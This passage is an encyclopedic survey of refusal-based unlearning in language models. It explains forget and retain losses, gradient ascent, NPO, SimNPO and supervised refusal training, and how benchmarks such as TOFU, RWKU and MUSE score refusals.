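# Refusal-Based Unlearning in Language Models

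## What unlearning asks of a language model

Refusal-based unlearning trains a language model to decline questions about material it should no longer reveal. When asked about a certain person or book, the unlearned model gives a short, readable reply such as "I don't have that information", where the original model would have answered. It still answers other questions as before. The technique is a form of machine unlearning, which aims to remove the influence of particular data from a model after training. Training a model to stop refusing is the reverse procedure.

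### Why forget, and why not retrain

Language models learn from more text than anyone can check by hand, and they can later repeat parts of it, including a private person's details or pages of a novel. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives two legal reasons why a developer may have to remove such material from a finished model: the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which lets people demand the removal of their data, and copyright lawsuits such as those against OpenAI and GitHub. A third motive is to remove dangerous knowledge. *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) mentions the worry that an AI assistant for biology could help someone overcome bottlenecks in developing a biological weapon.

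In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) consider the typical case for unlearning personal data to be a private individual who is mentioned in a single Wikipedia article and does not want a chatbot to answer questions about them. They expect people to invoke the "right to be forgotten" mostly over documents that are rare in the training data. It is much less clear what it would mean for a model to forget a former president.

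The clean solution is to delete the data and retrain the model from scratch. Researchers treat the retrained model as the ideal because it has learned nothing from the deleted material. But retraining is far too expensive, especially if removal requests keep arriving. The data can also be hard to find, because a model may have learned one fact from many places in its training text. Jin and colleagues compare finding them all to looking for a needle in a haystack. For most openly available models, outsiders cannot inspect that text.

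Practical methods therefore train the existing model a little further, and the retrained model serves as a standard of comparison. This standard is somewhat imprecise. Maini and colleagues point out that two models retrained without the deleted data, from different random starting points, can assign different probabilities to the same answer.

### The forget and retain objective

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these next-token probabilities add up to one. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the token that actually came next in the training text more probable. Fine-tuning continues this kind of training on a finished model, using a small, deliberately chosen dataset.

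The usual measure of error is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, averaged over the tokens of the answer. The error is about 0.1 for a correct token given probability 0.9, and about 4.6 for one given probability 0.01. Ordinary training lowers the cross-entropy.

Unlearning combines two such losses. In the general form that Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *RULE*, write down, the training looks for weights θ that minimise

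$$\mathbb{E}_{(x_f,y_f)\in D_f}\big[\ell_f(y_f\mid x_f;\theta)\big]\;+\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x_r,y_r)\in D_r}\big[\ell_r(y_r\mid x_r;\theta)\big]$$

Here $D_f$ is the forget set, the examples or questions whose content the model should no longer reveal, and $D_r$ is the retain set, on which the model should behave as before. The number λ sets how much weight retaining gets relative to forgetting. If λ is zero, nothing in the objective preserves the model's other behavior, and if λ is very large, the model forgets very little.

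Maini and colleagues try two retain losses. The first is cross-entropy on the retain answers. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-token probabilities of the original model and those of the model in training, computed at each position in a retain example. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when the two are identical. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the token in the reference answer, while KL divergence compares probabilities across the whole vocabulary.

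Neither option determines which examples belong in the retain set. The forget set is finite, but the model should keep everything else, and *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) stresses that nobody can list all of that.

Unlearning methods differ most in their forget loss. The most obvious forget loss reverses ordinary training to lower the probability of the original answer, without specifying what the model should answer instead. For example, Maini and colleagues' dataset includes a question about the genre in which Carmen Montenegro, an invented author, mostly writes. The answer is historical fiction. Suppose that the model gives the token "Historical" a probability of 0.9 at the point where it names the genre, and that unlearning cuts this to 0.01. The remaining 0.89 has to go to other tokens. The loss on the original token is 4.6 whether that probability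 goes to "Romance", a fragment of German, or the opening of an apology.

### One question, four outcomes

Zhang and colleagues show the effects of this freedom by using different methods to try to make a Llama 3 model forget the novelist Stephen King. They compare the resulting versions by asking each where King's family settled when he was 11.

The version trained by gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the original answers, produced only "Antwort", German for "answer". The version trained by negative preference optimization, a preference loss that marks the original answer as bad without naming a better one, repeated "11 years old?" over and over. Both outputs are gibberish. The version trained by SimNPO, a variant of negative preference optimization, began a normal sentence and ended it with "CONSEQUENTIAL, MASSACHUSETT", a garbled form of the second outcome, an invented answer. Zhang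 and colleagues' own method trains for refusals, the third outcome, and its version answered "I'm not familiar with Stephen King."

The fourth outcome is whatever a model would say if it had never read about King. No such model is available, but results on the fictional authors invented by Maini and colleagues suggest how it might behave. Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5 could not have known anything about these authors before being trained on them, yet their answers scored 0.36 and 0.44 on ROUGE-L recall, compared with 0.98 and 0.87 after training. ROUGE-L recall is roughly the share of the true answer's words that appear in the reply in the same order. The untrained models would have scored close to zero if they had replied "I don't know" each time, so they probably mostly produced plausible sentences that reused words from the question.

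A retrained model may well guess rather than refuse, unless some other part of its training has taught it to admit ignorance. A developer who trains a model to refuse is therefore adding a behaviour that retraining alone might not produce.

The case for asking an unlearned model to refuse is strongest when it would otherwise guess about a real person. Peleg and colleagues asked five unlearned models about Britney Spears's conservatorship, the legal guardianship she lived under for 13 years. Two produced false and damaging claims about her, one wrote about a different singer, one strung together unrelated names and dates, and one replied, "Unfortunately, I am unable to verify this information." Peleg and colleagues consider the bad outputs ethically and legally unacceptable, and blame them on methods that don't control what the model outputs instead. Both this example and the Stephen King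 one are single illustrations chosen by researchers whose own refusal method comes out best, so they show that such failures happen but not how often.

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*, sort the methods into three families according to what they do about the replacement:

- Suppression lowers the probability of the original answer without saying what should replace it.
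- Refusal-based unlearning trains the model to give a refusal target, a declining reply, to each forget-set question.
- Counterfactual tuning trains the model to give an invented answer in place of the true one.

The same algorithm can belong to different families of unlearning methods, depending on the answers it is trained on. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other, and the preferred answer can be a refusal or a fabrication. Ye and colleagues therefore list DPO under counterfactual tuning, which is how Jin and colleagues had used it, while Peleg and colleagues list it among methods that aim for refusal.

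### The benchmarks

Most results in this field come from a handful of public test sets. With some, researchers first train a model on new material and then have it unlearn that material, which makes it practical to compare the result with a model retrained without that material. Others target knowledge from a model's original training. This is closer to what a developer faces, but there is no retrained model to compare with.

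**TOFU**, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, belongs to the first kind. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors, fine-tuned models on all the pairs, and defined forget sets of 2, 10 or 20 authors. Because these authors appear in no other training data, a model fine-tuned only on the retain set is a valid stand-in for one retrained from scratch without the forget set. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for unlearning algorithms.

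TOFU's main forgetting score, called forget quality, measures how well a statistical test can tell the unlearned model from this stand-in. The test works on a quantity called the truth ratio:

$$R_{\text{truth}}=\frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}P(\hat a_i\mid q)^{1/|\hat a_i|}}{P(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

The numerator is the average probability of five false answers to the question $q$, and the denominator is the probability of a paraphrase of the true one, $\tilde a$. The exponents correct for answer length. The ratio is low if the model still assigns a higher probability to the true answer than to the false ones. Computing it for every forget-set question gives one distribution for the unlearned model and one for the stand-in. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then converts the largest gap between the two cumulative curves into a p-value, which is the forget quality. A value near 1 means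 the test detects no difference, and by convention a value below 0.05 means the models are distinguishable.

Forget quality scores from different splits are not directly comparable, because the gap needed to reach the 0.05 level depends on the number of questions. By the formula that Maini and colleagues give, that gap is about 0.30 with 40 questions (two authors) but only about 0.10 with 400 questions (twenty authors). A model that outputs gibberish may assign similarly tiny probabilities to true and false answers, which can give it a high forget quality score. Maini and colleagues therefore also report model utility, on which such a model does badly. Model utility is the harmonic mean of nine scores on the retained authors, real authors and general facts.

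**RWKU** (Real-World Knowledge Unlearning) targets famous people, in contrast to Maini and colleagues' private individual. Jin and colleagues picked 200 of the most famous people on Wikipedia because many models contain knowledge about them. They give the method under test only the target's name and the original model, with no forget set or retain set. The 13,131 forget probes include fill-in-the-blank sentences, direct questions, and adversarial prompts using tricks such as role play or another language. A further 11,379 probes cover neighbouring knowledge. After unlearning Stephen King, a model should be unable to identify who wrote *The Shining*, but it should still be able to identify who plays Jack Torrance in the film.

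MUSE (Machine Unlearning Six-Way Evaluation) tests unlearning on BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. It checks whether the model can still continue a passage word for word, whether it can answer questions about the content, and whether an outsider could detect that the passage was ever in the training data. The last check uses a membership inference attack, which exploits the fact that a model usually has a lower loss on text it was trained on, and compares the attack's success with its success on a retrained model. Unlearning can fail this check by leaving the loss too low or by making it abnormally high, since either can reveal that the passage was in the training data. The other three criteria, which concern the developer, are whether the model remains generally useful and whether the method can handle large forget sets and repeated requests. Only one of the eight methods tested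 avoided severe privacy leakage.

**WMDP** (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) covers hazardous knowledge in fields such as biosecurity and cybersecurity. Jin and colleagues count 4,157 multiple-choice questions in it, written by experts. **MLLMU-Bench** extends unlearning tests to multimodal models, which take images as well as text.

### How the scores treat a refusal

ROUGE-L recall is the most common forgetting score in this literature, and a lower score on the forget set usually counts as better. For example, the reference answer to the Carmen Montenegro question, "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction", has ten words.

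| Reply | Correct? | ROUGE-L recall |
|---|---|---|
| Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Romance | No | 0.8 |
| Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction | Yes | 0.5 |
| I do not know the answer | Declines | 0.1 |
| I'm not sure | Declines | 0.0 |

When forgetting is measured by word overlap with a reference answer, a false statement in the original wording gets a higher overlap score than a true one in different wording. A refusal shares almost no words with the reference, so it counts as better forgetting than either, even if the model still retains the fact. This affects all three types of forget probe in RWKU and the word-for-word and question-answering scores in MUSE.

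In Jin and colleagues' experiments, supervised refusal training (fine-tuning on questions paired with target refusals) lowered Llama 3's score on direct questions from 76.4 to 13.4 out of 100. Its score on fill-in-the-blank sentences about the same people fell only from 85.9 to 72.7. This is a sign of masked knowledge, which the model declines to state but still uses when the question takes another form.

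An ideal unlearned model would not score very low either. *TOFU*'s untrained models scored around 0.4, and *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports that several standard methods score well below the retrained model on this measure because their answers are mostly nonsense. Treating lower scores as better hides the difference between refusal, nonsense and real ignorance.

Other metrics give a refusal no automatic credit. The truth ratio compares the probabilities of true and false answers, so the text of a refusal isn't part of the calculation. Membership inference uses the model's loss on the original passages, and multiple-choice tests such as WMDP score the option the model picks rather than word overlap. On the retain set, ROUGE-L penalizes over-refusal, since a model that declines a question it should still answer loses nearly all the credit for it.

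## Gradient ascent and negative preference optimization

Gradient ascent (GA) and negative preference optimization (NPO) are the two standard suppression methods, and researchers usually test a new refusal method against both. Both lower the probability of the original answer, but they differ in how strongly they continue to lower it once it is low.

### Reversing the training step

Ordinary fine-tuning lowers the cross-entropy of an answer $y$ to a question $x$. Summed over the tokens of the answer, that loss is

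$$L(\theta)=-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)=-\sum_i \log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})$$

where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights θ gives to the whole answer. The gradient $\nabla L$ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a training step moves the weights the other way: $\theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta\nabla L$, with η setting the size of the step. GA changes the sign. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025) writes the update as $\theta \leftarrow \theta+\eta\nabla L$, which raises the loss on the forget-set answer. This amounts to ordinary descent on a new forget loss, $\ell_{\text{GA}}=\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$.

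The model learned the answer by descending the cross-entropy loss, so GA climbs that loss, which should roughly undo the learning. Cross-entropy cannot fall below zero, which it reaches when the answer has probability one, but GA minimizes its negative, which has no lower bound. Every tenfold cut in the answer's probability lowers the GA loss by about 2.3, whether the cut is from 1 to 0.1 or from one in a billion to one in ten billion, although no user would notice the second.

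GA also pushes harder as the target token becomes less likely. A language model gives every token a score, the logit, and turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If the target token has probability $p_t$, the derivative of $\log p_t$ is $1-p_t$ with respect to the token's own logit and $-p_j$ with respect to the logit of any other token $j$. GA therefore pushes the target's logit down in proportion to $1-p_t$. In the Carmen Montenegro example, this push grows about tenfold, from 0.1 to 0.99, as the probability of "Historical" falls from 0.9 to 0.01.

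These updates change weights that the model also uses for everything else. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) attributes gradient ascent's excesses to an "inverse confidence mechanism" and finds that the harm to other data closely tracks the effect on the forget set in size and timing.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, called the result catastrophic collapse. When they ran GA alone on TOFU's ten-author forget set, model utility quickly fell to zero. Forget quality improved briefly, then fell too. On the two-author set, forget quality peaked at the sixth training step. A developer could in principle stop training at the peak, but its timing varied from case to case, and the researchers could not identify a pattern.

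### Adding a retain term

The usual first repair is gradient difference, or GradDiff, which adds cross-entropy on the retain set:

$$\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_f\mid x_f)\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_r\mid x_r)\big]$$

A second variant keeps the GA term but replaces the retain term with KL divergence from the original model. Either retain term corrects the model when its behavior on retain examples starts to degrade. The combined loss still has no lower bound, because the retain loss cannot go below zero while the forget loss can keep falling. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that the GA term tends to dominate the updates despite the retain term.

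Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, compare GA with GradDiff, which adds a retain term. They unlearned ten TOFU authors from Llama-2-7B-chat, whose model utility was 0.62 at the start. GA reduced it to 0.00 and GradDiff only to 0.56, but forget quality was below 0.00000001 for both. GradDiff preserved most of the model's other abilities, but the model still didn't behave as if it had never learned about the forgotten authors.

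### From preference training to NPO

NPO changes the forget loss itself. Zhang, Lin and colleagues derived it from direct preference optimization (DPO). For a question $x$ with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a dispreferred answer $y_l$, the DPO loss is

$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\log r(y_w)-\log r(y_l)]\big),\qquad r(y)=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this training. Each logarithm measures how far an answer's probability has moved from its starting value. The function $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, called the inverse temperature, controls how quickly it saturates. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the other one.

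A forget set supplies only answers that the developer doesn't want. Zhang, Lin and colleagues therefore treated each original answer as $y_l$, deleted the term for $y_w$, and doubled the constant in front. If $r=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the answer's current probability divided by its original one, the loss becomes

$$\ell_{\text{NPO}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma(-\beta\log r)=\frac{2}{\beta}\log\big(1+r^{\beta}\big)$$

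As the answer's probability goes to zero, so does $r$, and the loss approaches $\log 1=0$. This is the floor that GA lacks. Differentiating the loss gives the GA gradient multiplied by a weight:

$$\nabla_\theta \ell_{\text{NPO}}=W\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x),\qquad W=\frac{2\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{\beta}+\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\beta}}$$

The two models are identical at the start, so W is 1 and the first NPO step is a GA step. W shrinks as the answer becomes less likely than under the reference model. With β = 0.1, a common setting, W decreases as follows.

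| Answer's probability compared with the reference | GA weight | NPO weight W | NPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 1 | 13.9 |
| $e^{10}$ (about 22,000) times lower | 1 | 0.54 | 6.3 |
| $e^{20}$ times lower | 1 | 0.24 | 2.5 |
| $e^{50}$ times lower | 1 | 0.013 | 0.13 |

In the second row, $e^{-10}$ raised to the power 0.1 is $e^{-1}$, or 0.368, so W is 2 × 0.368 / (0.368 + 1), or 0.54.

A ratio of 22,000 applies to the whole answer. Spread evenly over 20 tokens, it lowers each token's probability by a factor of only 1.65, for example from 0.9 to about 0.55. The model would still be more likely than not to produce each token, given the ones before it. A ratio of $e^{50}$ would lower the same probability to about 0.07. A weight that stays high for a while is therefore useful for long answers. A larger β makes W fall sooner, and as β approaches zero, NPO turns back into GA.

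### How fast each method drifts

Because W never reaches zero, NPO also keeps moving away from the original model, but more and more slowly. Suppose a step at full weight lowers the answer's log-probability by one. GA then makes the answer $e^{10}$ times less likely in 10 steps and $e^{50}$ times less likely in 50. NPO with β = 0.1 needs about 14 and 760 steps for the same reductions.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues proved a general version of this in 2024 for logistic regression, in which a linear model, much simpler than a language model, chooses between two labels. They assume that the inputs have at least as many dimensions as there are forget examples, that the inputs are bounded in length and nearly perpendicular to one another, and that training uses no retain loss. The distance from the starting weights then grows in proportion to the number of steps under GA, but only with the logarithm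 of that number under NPO, which they describe as exponentially slower. When inputs are nearly perpendicular, unlearning one example barely affects the others. This isn't true of twenty questions about the same author, so the theorem explains why NPO is gentler but doesn't put a limit on how much damage NPO can do to a language model.

In the original NPO experiments, NPO with a retain loss was the only method tested whose forget quality stayed above 0.05 on TOFU's twenty-author split. After the weight on the retain loss was retuned, it also exceeded 0.05 when the forget set was 50% or 90% of the data. Surprisingly, raising this weight from 0 to 2 improved forgetting as well as utility, but raising it to 5 made forgetting worse.

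Later tests on newer models gave less uniform results. In Li and colleagues' comparison of methods on Llama 3.1 8B, NPO's advantage over GradDiff depended on a large forget set. Their forgetting score averages four measures of memorization and rises as the model forgets. With twenty authors to forget, NPO scored 0.57, the same as a retrained model, while GradDiff scored 0.45 and lost far more utility. With two authors, NPO scored 0.31 and GradDiff 0.32, both well below the retrained model's 0.53.

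NPO can also push an answer's probability too low. Its loss is lowest when the answer has probability zero, but a model that had never learned the fact would still give the answer some probability. Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, measured this gap on GPT-2 Small, which has only 124 million parameters. Kaleem taught the model the birth cities of invented people, then used NPO with β = 0.1 and a retain term to unlearn 48 of these facts. A version that had never learned those 48 facts gave the correct city an average log-probability of −9.0. Two NPO runs that stayed within the study's limits on general damage gave −33 and −36. This is unsurprising given the weight formula, because if the original model was nearly certain of the city, W is still about 0.58 when the log-probability reaches −9.

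Some of that drop was general damage, since NPO also lowered the correct city by 10 to 17 for people whom no version of the model had been taught about. It lowered the facts to be forgotten by a further 8 to 10. On Qwen3-0.6B-Base, where most of the NPO runs needed a looser damage limit, this excess was 13 to 32. These are very small models, but the concern also applies to larger ones. Fan and colleagues report a privacy leakage score of 108.9 for NPO on MUSE's news articles, using Llama-2-7B. The score is zero for a retrained model and was −98.7 before unlearning, so NPO overshot the target by about as much as the original model had missed it. The passages can then be identified by their abnormally high loss.

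### SimNPO

Fan and colleagues trace two of NPO's weaknesses to its reference model. Every answer starts with a weight near 1, so NPO behaves much like GA during the first pass through the data, when much of the utility loss occurs. NPO also measures progress only by distance from the reference, regardless of how hard an answer is to remove. In their TOFU test, forget quality was 0.81 on the longer half of the answers and 0.58 on the shorter half.

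Their variant, SimNPO, drops the reference model and divides the answer's log-probability by its length in tokens, $|y|$:

$$\ell_{\text{SimNPO}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\!\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right)$$

This leaves out an optional margin that they normally set to zero. The weight on the GA gradient becomes

$$W'=\frac{1}{|y|}\cdot\frac{2\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{\beta/|y|}}{1+\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{\beta/|y|}}$$

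For a well-memorized answer W′ starts close to $1/|y|$, so short answers get the larger share of the early training.

On the ten-author split, SimNPO reached a forget quality of 0.99 against NPO's 0.79, with almost the same utility (0.58 and 0.57). Li and colleagues found the opposite ranking on Llama 3.1 8B with twenty authors, where SimNPO's forgetting score was 0.18 and NPO's was 0.57. The two groups used different models and measures of forgetting, and the strength of both methods depends on their settings, so these results don't establish that SimNPO is generally better than NPO.

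### Where the removed probability goes

The derivatives that describe GA's effect on the target token also describe its effect on every other token. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) gives a simple estimate of this effect by assuming that the other tokens' probabilities stay in the same ratio to each other. If the target's probability falls from $p_t$ to zero, a runner-up's probability rises from $p_s$ to $p_s/(1-p_t)$. For example, if the target "Historical" starts at 0.9 and "Romance" at 0.06, "Romance" ends up at 0.6.

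This probably understates the effect. GA raises every other token's logit in proportion to that token's probability, so likely alternatives rise more than unlikely ones. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and shows that it is stronger when the penalized answer is already improbable. GA's late steps do little for forgetting and mostly strengthen the outputs that have become most likely.

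After unlearning with GA or NPO, a model sometimes gives the same fact in other words. Li and colleagues sampled many answers from the original model and found that the most probable ones were also the closest in meaning to the true answer. Both GA and NPO at first made those answers more likely. After applying NPO to Llama 3.2 1B, they asked it what language Hsiao Yun-Hwa, one of TOFU's invented authors, writes her books in. It correctly replied, "She mainly writes in English." The original sentence's probability had fallen to 0.06, and the reply's ROUGE-L score was only 0.20, so by the usual metrics the model had largely forgotten the fact.

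If training continues, the probability of the second most likely token can fall as well. *ReLearn* (2025) describes a "probability seesaw" on Llama 2, in which NPO moved the second most likely token up to first place, while GA pushed down the likely tokens in turn until random ones shared the probability. Gemma started with nearly all its probability on one token, so it had no good second choice and went straight to random tokens. Generated text then often gets stuck in a loop. Li and colleagues' GA model answered a question about the jobs of an author's parents by repeating the word "always" to the end of the reply.

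Work from 2026 reports the same range of outputs:

- Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, show an NPO-trained model producing a string of repeated tokens when asked about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its cardiovascular risks.
- Peleg and colleagues unlearned the Challenger disaster and then asked which letter is the first to appear a second time in the word "Challenger". The answer is L. The NPO version gave "C" in a fluent sentence, and the GradDiff version began with "S", a letter that isn't in the word.
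- In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), the typical failure is repeated tokens for GA and repeated sentences for NPO, while refusal training produced no gibberish at all.

The model should still have answered the Challenger question, so its failure also shows that suppression spread to a word that merely appeared in the forget set.

No choice of β would prevent these outputs, because neither forget loss depends on what replaces the original answer. Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* that suppressed models invent facts or degenerate because training gives them no replacement answer.

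Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that models trained with NPO and a retain loss tend to answer forget-set questions in the usual sentence pattern but with the wrong details. They suspect that the retain loss preserves the pattern while NPO removes the fact. If so, a better retain set will make the output more readable, but also more likely to be false but believable.

### The case for suppression

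Despite these problems, suppression has advantages that are hard to match with refusal training. The most practical is that it needs no refusal text. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) points out that supervised refusal training and DPO with refusals apply only to question-and-answer data, because they need a refusal to train on. GA and NPO can work directly on a chapter of a novel or a news article, so nobody has to guess which questions users will ask about it.

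GA and NPO also suppress the original answer directly. A model trained to refuse can learn to open its reply with an apology while the fact stays almost as available as before, and RWKU's fill-in-the-blank results suggest that this happens. The GA and NPO losses penalize such a model because they stay high as long as the original answer remains probable.

With suitable training data, the effect can extend well beyond the original wording. Peleg and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-3B on facts about the Challenger disaster. They counted a fact as forgotten only if no direct, reversed or indirect version of the question elicited it. With an earlier training set, NPO left 96% of the facts recoverable and GradDiff left 16%. With their own set, which includes reversed questions and a much wider range of retain questions, these figures fell to 12% and 4%. GradDiff's average accuracy on retain questions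 also rose from 23.8% to 45.2%, not far below the original model's 51.1%. Their refusal method did better on both measures, leaving no facts recoverable and scoring 50.5% on retain questions. But the gap was small, and some of the failures that researchers have attributed to suppression may be due to poor training data.

By some measures, GA and NPO also preserve more of the knowledge a model is meant to keep. Ye and colleagues found that Llama 3 lost less of this knowledge per unit of forgetting with either method than with refusal training, though NPO had no such advantage on Mistral.

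The most principled argument against refusal is that it may be the wrong output if unlearning should produce the model that retraining would have produced, because a retrained model often guesses. Zhang, Lin and colleagues consider "I don't know" good enough for keeping unwanted content out of a model's replies, but not for imitating a retrained model. Forget quality scores on TOFU support their view. In Fan and colleagues' ten-author test, supervised refusal training scored below 0.00000001 and NPO scored 0.79.

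This argument is convincing for invented authors, because a wrong guess about them harms nobody, but it is much weaker for real people. A developer who removes facts about real people needs to make the original answer less likely and also control what the model says instead. Chen and colleagues train for both by applying an NPO loss only to the words that carry the forgotten fact and using a separate loss to teach the model how to decline.

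## Training a refusal as the target answer

Gradient ascent and NPO don't specify what the model should answer instead. The simplest way to specify this is supervised refusal training, which trains the model to give a refusal with the same loss used to train the original answer. The method dates from 2023 or earlier, and many later refusal methods add to it or try to fix its problems.

### Knowledge sanitization

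In *Knowledge Sanitization of Large Language Models*, Ishibashi and Shimodaira (2023) compared the method to redacting the sensitive parts of a document so that the rest can circulate. They objected that earlier unlearning methods ignored what the model would say in place of the secret. A model that no longer gives John Smith's address as 1234 Oak Street may give it as 9876 Main Street, which protects Smith but misleads the user. They instead trained the model to answer "I don't know".

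The researchers built their training data from TriviaQA, a set of 95,000 trivia questions. For each run, they picked five answers at random and took 16 questions for each. If the answer was Rudyard Kipling, one of the questions might be "Who wrote the poem 'If'?" They replaced the answers in all 80 question-answer pairs with "I don't know" and mixed in about 450 pairs with other, unaltered answers. This ratio of 15 to 85 had worked best in preliminary tests. They then fine-tuned the model with ordinary cross-entropy loss, using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices that are added to them. They applied LoRA only to the model's MLP layers because earlier research had linked those layers to factual knowledge.

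The test questions were new to the model but had the same answers as the training questions. The results for LLaMA-7B were:

| Version | Correct on forget questions | Correct on retain questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.0% | 49.9% |
| Refusal pairs and retain pairs | 7.0% | 49.8% |
| Refusal pairs only | 1.4% | 11.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The model also declined questions it had never seen, so it had clearly learned more than the 80 fixed replies. Without the retain pairs, it refused far too often, although it still did better than gradient ascent without retain data.

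When trained with retain pairs, LLaMA answered "I don't know" to 74.3% of the forget questions, and another 18.7% of its replies were neither correct nor "I don't know". These may include the invented answers that the method was supposed to prevent. The model also refused 10.2% of the retain questions. Its share of correct answers to those questions hardly changed, while its share of wrong answers fell from 50.1% to 40.0%, so on balance the refusals replaced wrong answers. GPT-J, a weaker model, showed a similar pattern.

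### The "I don't know" baseline and rejection tuning

Maini and colleagues included the method among TOFU's four baselines. They paired each question about an author to be forgotten with a reply such as "I do not know the answer", and minimized the sum of the cross-entropy losses on these pairs and on retain pairs. For each forget example, they drew one retain example at random. They called the method "preference optimization", which is misleading because the training involves no comparison between answers. They also tried DPO, but found it unstable and hard to optimize.

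Model utility first dropped sharply as forget quality improved, then gradually recovered as forget quality declined. GradDiff followed a similar pattern, and Maini and colleagues suspect that both methods balance their forget and retain losses in an unstable way. None of the four baselines reached a forget quality of 0.05 on the two-author split, even when the researchers doubled training to ten epochs (passes through the forget set).

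Jin and colleagues tested the method on RWKU and called it rejection tuning. Since RWKU has no forget set, a developer must produce questions about the person and pair them with refusals. In their tests, the method worked much better on direct questions than on fill-in-the-blank sentences.

Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) later tested rejection tuning more strictly in *Unlearning That Lasts*. They unlearned ten RWKU targets at once from Phi-3 Mini (3.8 billion parameters). A second language model judged the answers, and a fact counted as forgotten only if the unlearned model failed on all nine paraphrases of the question, both when asked alone and when asked after a few unrelated questions and answers. By this standard, rejection tuning made the model forget very little. It still knew 74.8% of the facts tested by direct questions, down from 78.6% before unlearning, and 89.1% of those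 tested by fill-in-the-blank sentences, down from 91.0%.

This may partly reflect weak training. Singh and colleagues report only one learning rate for rejection tuning, 0.0000005. They report three for DPO, and raising the rate from 0.000002 to 0.00001 lowered the fill-in-the-blank figure from 78.9% to 48.2%. The two losses differ, so the same rates might not suit both, but the model might well have forgotten more if rejection tuning had used a higher rate. Its general abilities were also nearly unchanged, as one would expect if training had barely altered it.

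### Why the loss is stable

If $y^{\text{ref}}$ is the refusal target for question $x$, the forget loss is

$$\ell_{\text{refuse}}=-\log \pi_\theta(y^{\text{ref}}\mid x)=-\sum_i \log \pi_\theta(y^{\text{ref}}_i\mid x,y^{\text{ref}}_{<i})$$

The loss reaches its minimum of zero when the model gives the whole refusal a probability of one. GA's loss has no such floor.

Refusal training also differs from GA in that its updates shrink as training succeeds, whereas GA's grow. If the next refusal token has probability $q$, the loss pushes its logit up in proportion to $1-q$. This push is strongest at the start, when the refusal is unlikely, and approaches zero as the model learns it.

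Unlike gradient ascent (GA), refusal training also specifies the correct token at every position of the reply, so it does not push the model toward gibberish.

None of this guarantees that the rest of the model stays intact. The early updates are large, and the weights they change are also used to answer other questions. Maini and colleagues' zigzag shows that a forget loss with a floor can still disrupt a model before the retain loss repairs the damage.

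### Choosing the refusal text

Ishibashi and Shimodaira used one fixed string, "I don't know", as the target answer. This is meant to prevent the model from substituting an invented fact. A developer can also check in advance that the string is harmless and easily recognize it in the output. "I don't know" worked better than the alternatives they tried, such as "I cannot provide an answer".

Maini and colleagues drew refusals from a pool of 100 phrasings. They give no reason, but a varied pool presumably keeps the model from tying refusal to one exact string and keeps its replies from all sounding alike. It also raises the minimum loss. If training picks one of the 100 phrasings at random each time, the model's best strategy is to give each a probability of 0.01, so the average loss per refusal cannot fall below log 100, about 4.6. Training remains stable because the loss still has a minimum.

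Peleg and colleagues used each model's own refusal as the target answer. They asked each model questions it could not answer, such as what the currency of Thalvoria is (no such country exists) or what Abraham Lincoln ate for breakfast on a particular day in 1863. Llama typically replied, "I am unable to verify this information." Using the model's own wording is meant to avoid teaching it an unfamiliar way of speaking, and it should make training easier because the model already links such replies to gaps in its knowledge.

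In a test on the Challenger disaster with Llama-3.2-3B, training on a refusal in the model's own words left 8% of the facts recoverable, and adding "Unfortunately," to the start of the refusal reduced this to zero. "Sorry," and "Actually," did the same, but the model then answered slightly fewer retain questions correctly. The original refusal may have been less effective because it began with "I", which also opens many ordinary replies and so doesn't commit the model to refusing, whereas "Unfortunately," rarely leads into a direct answer. The evidence is thin, since the test covered 25 facts and 8% is only two of them.

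### Where the plain loss stops

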